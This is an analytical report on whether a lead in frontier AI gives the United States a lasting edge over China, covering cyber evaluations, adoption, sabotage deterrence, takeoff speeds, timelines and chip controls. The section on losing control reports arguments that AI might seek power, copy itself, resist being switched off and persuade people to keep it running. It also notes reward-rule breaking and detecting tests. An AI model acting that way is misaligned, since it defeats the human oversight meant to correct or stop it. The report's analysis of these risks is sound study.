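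Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the Mythos announcement. Its one success in ten attempts is not clearly worse than Mythos's three, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. But when Kimi K3 came out, the best American models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

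The ability to find software flaws seems to have spread faster than the ability to exploit them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws in source code and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Anthropic expected many others to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The overall lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in October is at the short end of that forecast.

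A leader's advantage can grow even if it holds each new ability alone for only a short time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities now double every four months instead of every eight. At the old rate, a seven-month lead would have made the leader's models 1.8 times as capable at hacking as the follower's. At the new rate, it makes them 3.4 times as capable. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

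### Ding's case for adoption over invention

Being first may matter much less for economic power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, through their whole economies than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it had more engineers who could bring machine tools and mass production into ordinary factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, yet it did not overtake the United States, where more industries adopted computers.

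Such changes have been slow. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but electricity did not transform productivity in American factories until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around electric motors. If AI spreads on a similar timescale, a six-month lead in the technology itself will hardly matter.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply Ding's argument to AI in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* and think China may be years ahead in adoption. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But the robots and ports mostly show that China is good at older kinds of automation. Klaassen and McDonald report that only 40% of American and European firms have built AI into their work, but give no Chinese figure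 for comparison. Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research record suggests.

AI could break the historical pattern by doing some of the adoption work itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to find scarce engineers and retrain the workforce. A company with AI as capable as its staff could have it study the existing work, write the connecting software, test it and teach people to use it. The same AI could do this in thousands of companies at once, if there were enough chips to run it.

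Physical and social steps would still take time. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Suppose an army needs eight years to introduce a new kind of drone: three for design and software, three for factories and production, and two for training and new tactics. If AI makes design and software ten times as fast and factories and production twice as fast, but training and tactics still take two years, the total falls to 3.8 years. Cutting it to about ten months would require a tenfold speed-up of every stage.

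Faster adoption would also help a follower whose models were good enough to do the same work. It would favour the leader mainly if adoption required abilities that only the leader's models had, or more chips than the follower could get. There is little sign yet that having the best models makes a country adopt AI quickly. Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th for adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore.

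### How armies absorb AI

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls an American lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. It gives no measurements of this delay, only explanations from people it interviewed. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that soldiers can trust. The programmes need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to equipment that wasn't designed for AI. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. In March, the US Army announced a project to build AI that works without one, but the project is still at an early stage.

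Military history partly supports the view that armies take time to learn how to use new technology. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany showed in 1940 how much they could achieve when combined with radios and aircraft. However, war can force armies to learn faster. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points to Ukraine, which has built AI into its drones and adapts them during the fighting. Armies also already use AI for intelligence and planning, which don't require new weapons.

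Slow absorption does not by itself cancel a lead. If both armies take three years to put a new AI capability into service and the follower gets the technology six months late, the leader still fields it six months earlier. But if the follower takes only two years, it is ready six months before the leader. The longer absorption takes, the more easily differences in how fast armies absorb the technology can outweigh a laboratory lead.

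The United States has already made it harder for its own agencies to use the frontier models its companies build. Anthropic was the first company to put such models on the government's classified networks. After it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

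### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival could try to stop the leader before it built superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that the state might gain dominance or lose control of the system. They could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

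Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence through the threat of sabotage deserves further study but see serious problems with it. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers stop relying on a few huge data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. AI also improves continuously, so states have no clear line to avoid crossing. And if AI made data centres very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. A state might then fire on a building because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

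That problem is worse when one side leads in hacking. An American project could use its better models to protect itself and to attack Chinese data centres, while China's weaker models would be less useful for both. The threat of sabotage would then be less mutual, and China would have to rely more on missiles. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada are meant to make such a threat less dangerous.

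Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

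### Is one more step ever decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the goal of a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. AI at level 30 might let a country dominate a rival at level 15, but there may be no level that gives dominance over a rival just one level behind. In that case, the leader would have to get far ahead, and the follower could prevent this by copying, stealing model weights or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

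This is a good argument against treating the first country to reach some threshold as the winner, but it is weaker if the lead compounds. If each level takes a month at the old pace and progress then speeds up tenfold, a country that stays six months behind will be 60 levels behind, four times the gap in the example.

One argument for doubting that an intelligence explosion would benefit the leading country is that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and very fast progress makes losing control more likely. But AI that escaped its developers could threaten the follower as well as the leader.

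Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these arguments to revise a simple game. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and only their order matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual view: hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Usual view: race** | 4 | 2 |
| **Revised: hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Revised: race** | 3 | 1 |

On the usual view, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the revised game, racing is better only if the rival also races. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are equally good, so even a small chance that the rival will race would favour racing. The case for restraint therefore depends on two further claims in the paper, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Both are more plausible if each country can check what the other is doing.

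### A winner that loses control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They argue that the third changes what winning means. A decisive advantage could let a country put itself at the top of the international order, but if its AI escaped control, the AI would take that position instead.

The argument starts from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, which many different goals can produce, so developers may not discover its real goals until it is in use. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A superintelligence could therefore seek power without hostility towards people, and copy itself or persuade people to keep it running. Racing to build AI makes this more likely because safe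 AI takes longer to build, secrecy limits outside criticism, and the least cautious developer may finish first.

Some evidence suggests that a superintelligence might be hard to control. AI systems have already broken rules to get rewards, and they can often detect when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues accept that its goals might not conflict with human ones. If a superintelligence turns out to be easy to control, the third danger largely disappears, but the other two remain.

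They also reject Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States should build a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. They think this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to slow down. They prefer joint safety research, which could help even if attempts to limit AI failed, because whichever country reached superintelligence first would know more about how to control it.

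## How the verdict changes with takeoff speed and timelines

Whether an AI lead compounds depends partly on how fast capability rises once AI does the research, and on when that begins. A six-month lead would matter far more in a three-month takeoff than in a ten-year one. It would also matter more in 2028, when China will probably still be short of advanced chips, than in the late 2030s, when it may make enough of its own.

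### A takeoff shorter than the lag

If a follower six months behind repeats the leader's path exactly and the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower begins. The follower still relies on human researchers, and the leader may not have released anything new for it to copy. Three months is too short to build a large data centre and too short for most government action. The American chip rule of November 2026 gave data centres above its threshold 90 days to obtain a licence, about as long as the whole takeoff.

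In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends almost entirely on the chips, models and security each country has at the start. In a takeoff lasting years, it also depends on what each country adds along the way, because the follower can build data centres, copy methods and automate its own research before the leader's takeoff ends.

If a follower repeats the leader's path six months later, the leader's monopoly lasts six months, whether the takeoff takes three months or ten years. But a fast takeoff leaves the follower much weaker during that time. After a three-month takeoff, the follower spends the first three months of the monopoly with AI from before the takeoff, whereas after a ten-year takeoff it is already nine and a half years into its own. To make the advantage last, the leader would have to use the six months to stop the follower from finishing, most plausibly through cyberattacks.

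Even a takeoff of 18 or 36 months may not help the follower much, because in Gan's model most of the progress comes in the last six months.

### When AI might automate AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
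- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff here begins with the Superhuman AI Researcher. An Automated Coder could come earlier, since people might still have to decide which experiments to run.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

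Fist and colleagues collected statements from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported the view of DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported the view of Legg, another DeepMind founder. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) gives more sceptical forecasts, as does the AI researcher Ege Erdil in Patel's interview with him and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

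| Made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "True automated researcher" | target of March 2028 |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI builds its successor by itself | perhaps 1–2 years away |
| February 2026 | METR | Over 99% of AI research tasks automated | about 2032 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
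| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within 2–3 years |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
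| November 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |

Most of these dates fall before 2030, but Altman's is a goal, and he and Amodei run companies that benefit from high expectations. Legg's milestone is also easier to reach than the others, because it requires only AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which need not include frontier AI research. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

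The AI Futures Project explained in August how it estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive. In the simplest version, it estimates how many times faster AI makes coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at the same rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The remainder would then take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, reaching it in May 2028. Anthropic's staff survey suggested a fourfold speed-up, and one adjusted estimate of the doubling time was three and a half months, which together would give May 2027. With Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up, only 4%, and his five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030.

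The November forecast rests heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that figure by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters could not establish why their model had been wrong, which is a reason for caution about its next predictions.

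Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks many people overreacted to METR's findings. Anthropic had good reason to give its more productive researchers extra compute for experiments. Doubling it would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, leaving AI responsible for a factor of about 1.5. Tadepalli also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, far below the sevenfold speed-up in an earlier explanation of METR's result. However, GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so the survey misses part of AI's contribution.

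Arrival in the 2030s also remains plausible because the AI Futures model is sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added methods based on coding speed and company revenue, which gave similar dates to the old one. But METR's own forecast of 2032 may now be too late, because it predates METR's findings about Anthropic.

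### How long the takeoff might last

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about three times as long as the present six-month lag. They later revised the measured pace to 75%, which would shorten the period somewhat.

The August version of their model gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability because it accounted for the need to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from most software improvements. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that other delays would make the takeoff from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI last more than six months. But Halstead thought a takeoff of more than five years was quite unlikely if AI also speeds up hardware research.

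Tadepalli gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack data about other fields, and collecting it could take a long time. METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they aren't evidence either way. If Tadepalli is right, AI could reach the research milestone in 2027 and still take years to surpass experts in military planning, engineering or medicine.

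### When China could make enough chips

In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The hardest part of making these chips domestically is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine patterns on chips. Only ASML has made the machines that do this.

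More recent production figures make the early date look demanding. Fist and colleagues put the American advantage in producing AI computing power at 50–100 times. The table shows when China could catch up if its output started gaining on America's in August 2026:

| Growth of Chinese output relative to American output | One-tenth of American output | Equal output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | late 2028 to late 2029 | 2032–2033 |
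| 50% a year | 2030–2032 | 2036–2037 |

China's compute, including foreign chips, is now roughly one-tenth of America's. Chinese factories could therefore replace those imports well before they matched American production. But Anthropic expects Huawei's output to fall relative to Nvidia's in 2027, and each year without a gain delays both by a year.

American policy could also change them. China can still buy much of the older deep ultraviolet equipment that its chip industry needs. The proposed MATCH Act would require the United States to impose controls on the most important of these machines throughout China, either with allied governments or alone. In August, Congress was due to consider it as part of the annual defence bill.

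### Why a later explosion would favour China

The AI Futures Project argues that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion does not happen until the 2030s. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, but thinks the United States could keep a strong lead beyond 2035 if enforcement is strict. A delay to 2032 would therefore help China much more under weak enforcement.

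China's advantage in electricity matters less before 2030, because power is of limited use without chips. Once China has enough chips, power could become the main constraint. Fist and colleagues report that China generated about as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025. It added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. In one projection, data centres use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030. The same data centres would use less than half that share of China's. New American transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, though faster permitting could shorten this.

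These trends improve China's chances but don't put China ahead. Equal compute would remove one cause of the lag, but American laboratories might still have better methods and more experience. The United States would also have several more years in which partly automated research could widen the gap. If American laboratories kept improving at 1.9 times the old pace and Chinese ones stayed at the old pace, a six-month gap in late 2026 would grow to almost six years of progress at that old pace by late 2032. A later explosion clearly favours China only if its laboratories keep up during the years before it.

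### The six cases

In the table, a fast takeoff lasts less than six months, a moderate one six months to three years, and a slow one longer. The dates refer to the start of the takeoff. The table assumes that the United States begins about six months ahead if the takeoff starts before 2030, and that countries keep control of their AI.

| Takeoff and arrival | Who benefits | Do followers keep pace? | Do chip controls bind? | What could flip the verdict |
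|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, before 2030 | United States | No | Existing shortages do; new controls come too late | Spillover, through theft of the finished model |
| Moderate, before 2030 | United States | The lag may hold, but the gap grows | Yes, most strongly | China's compute share |
| Slow, before 2030 | The better adopter | Mostly | At first, then less | Higher returns to research |
| Fast, 2030s | The country that automates first | No | Only if they have kept China short of chips | The follower automating before the leader |
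| Moderate, 2030s | Neither clearly; China gains from the delay | Yes, if China has enough chips | Only if they cover equipment | China's compute share |
| Slow, 2030s | The better adopter, perhaps China | Yes | Hardly | The follower failing to automate |

Some combinations of timeline and takeoff speed are more likely than others. If AI's help to researchers grows quickly, full automation will probably come early and be followed by a short takeoff. If automation takes until the late 2030s because some tasks are hard to automate, similar obstacles may also slow the takeoff.

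In a fast takeoff before 2030, theft is the follower's best chance. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. But a theft at the start of the takeoff might not be enough. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips would take about 16 months to repeat a five-month takeoff. To catch up sooner, it would have to steal a model from near the end of the takeoff, and even then it could run far fewer copies than the leader.

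Chip controls have the most effect in a moderate takeoff before 2030. Such a takeoff lasts long enough for chip sales, smuggling and foreign data centres to matter, but probably not long enough for China to build a competitive chip industry. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and argues that it matters more as AI improves, because compute can increasingly replace human researchers. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the advantage at about seven to one.

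China could offset much of its compute disadvantage by pooling its chips. If both countries divide their compute among companies in the same way, a ninefold disadvantage would lengthen China's takeoff from 18 months to 54 under the square-root rule. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, a single Chinese project would have 12% of the world's AI compute and OpenAI 20%, so the same takeoff would take the Chinese project 23 months. These figures don't include spillover or growth in compute. The AI Futures Project has so far seen no sign that China has merged its AI projects.

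Google's recent progress suggests that a company with better internal models won't necessarily keep extending its lead. Tadepalli points out that Google had largely caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public releases by November, after being well behind six months earlier. But Google has vast numbers of chips, so its recovery is weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do.

A slow takeoff that starts before 2030 could outlast the controls. If it began in 2028 and took six years, Chinese factories might supply enough chips before it ended. But if returns to research rose along the way and progress suddenly accelerated while China was still short of chips, the United States would benefit much as it would in a moderate takeoff.

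By the 2030s, the United States might no longer lead in AI. In a fast takeoff, a lead of just a few months in automating research could decide which country finishes first, and China could gain that lead despite having trailed for years. A moderate takeoff would give the trailing country more time to respond, if it had enough compute. Controls on chipmaking equipment could matter greatly in either case, but they would have to begin years before takeoff because chip factories take so long to develop.

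Governments must therefore choose before they know how AI will develop. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a RAND paper that recommends spending money now to keep the United States' options open. Its proposals include gathering better information about AI and computing power abroad, and developing technology to verify possible agreements. These would be useful at several takeoff speeds, but they would have to be ready before a fast takeoff began.

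In a slow takeoff in the 2030s, even strong secrecy or restricted chip sales might not leave China far behind. If the leader improved by one unit a month and a follower with a tenth of its compute managed 0.32 units through its own research, Gan's rate of spillover would hold the gap at about 6.5 units. Halving spillover would double the gap to about 13 units, or just over a year of the leader's progress. A follower that failed to automate its research could fall further behind for a decade, even with plenty of chips.
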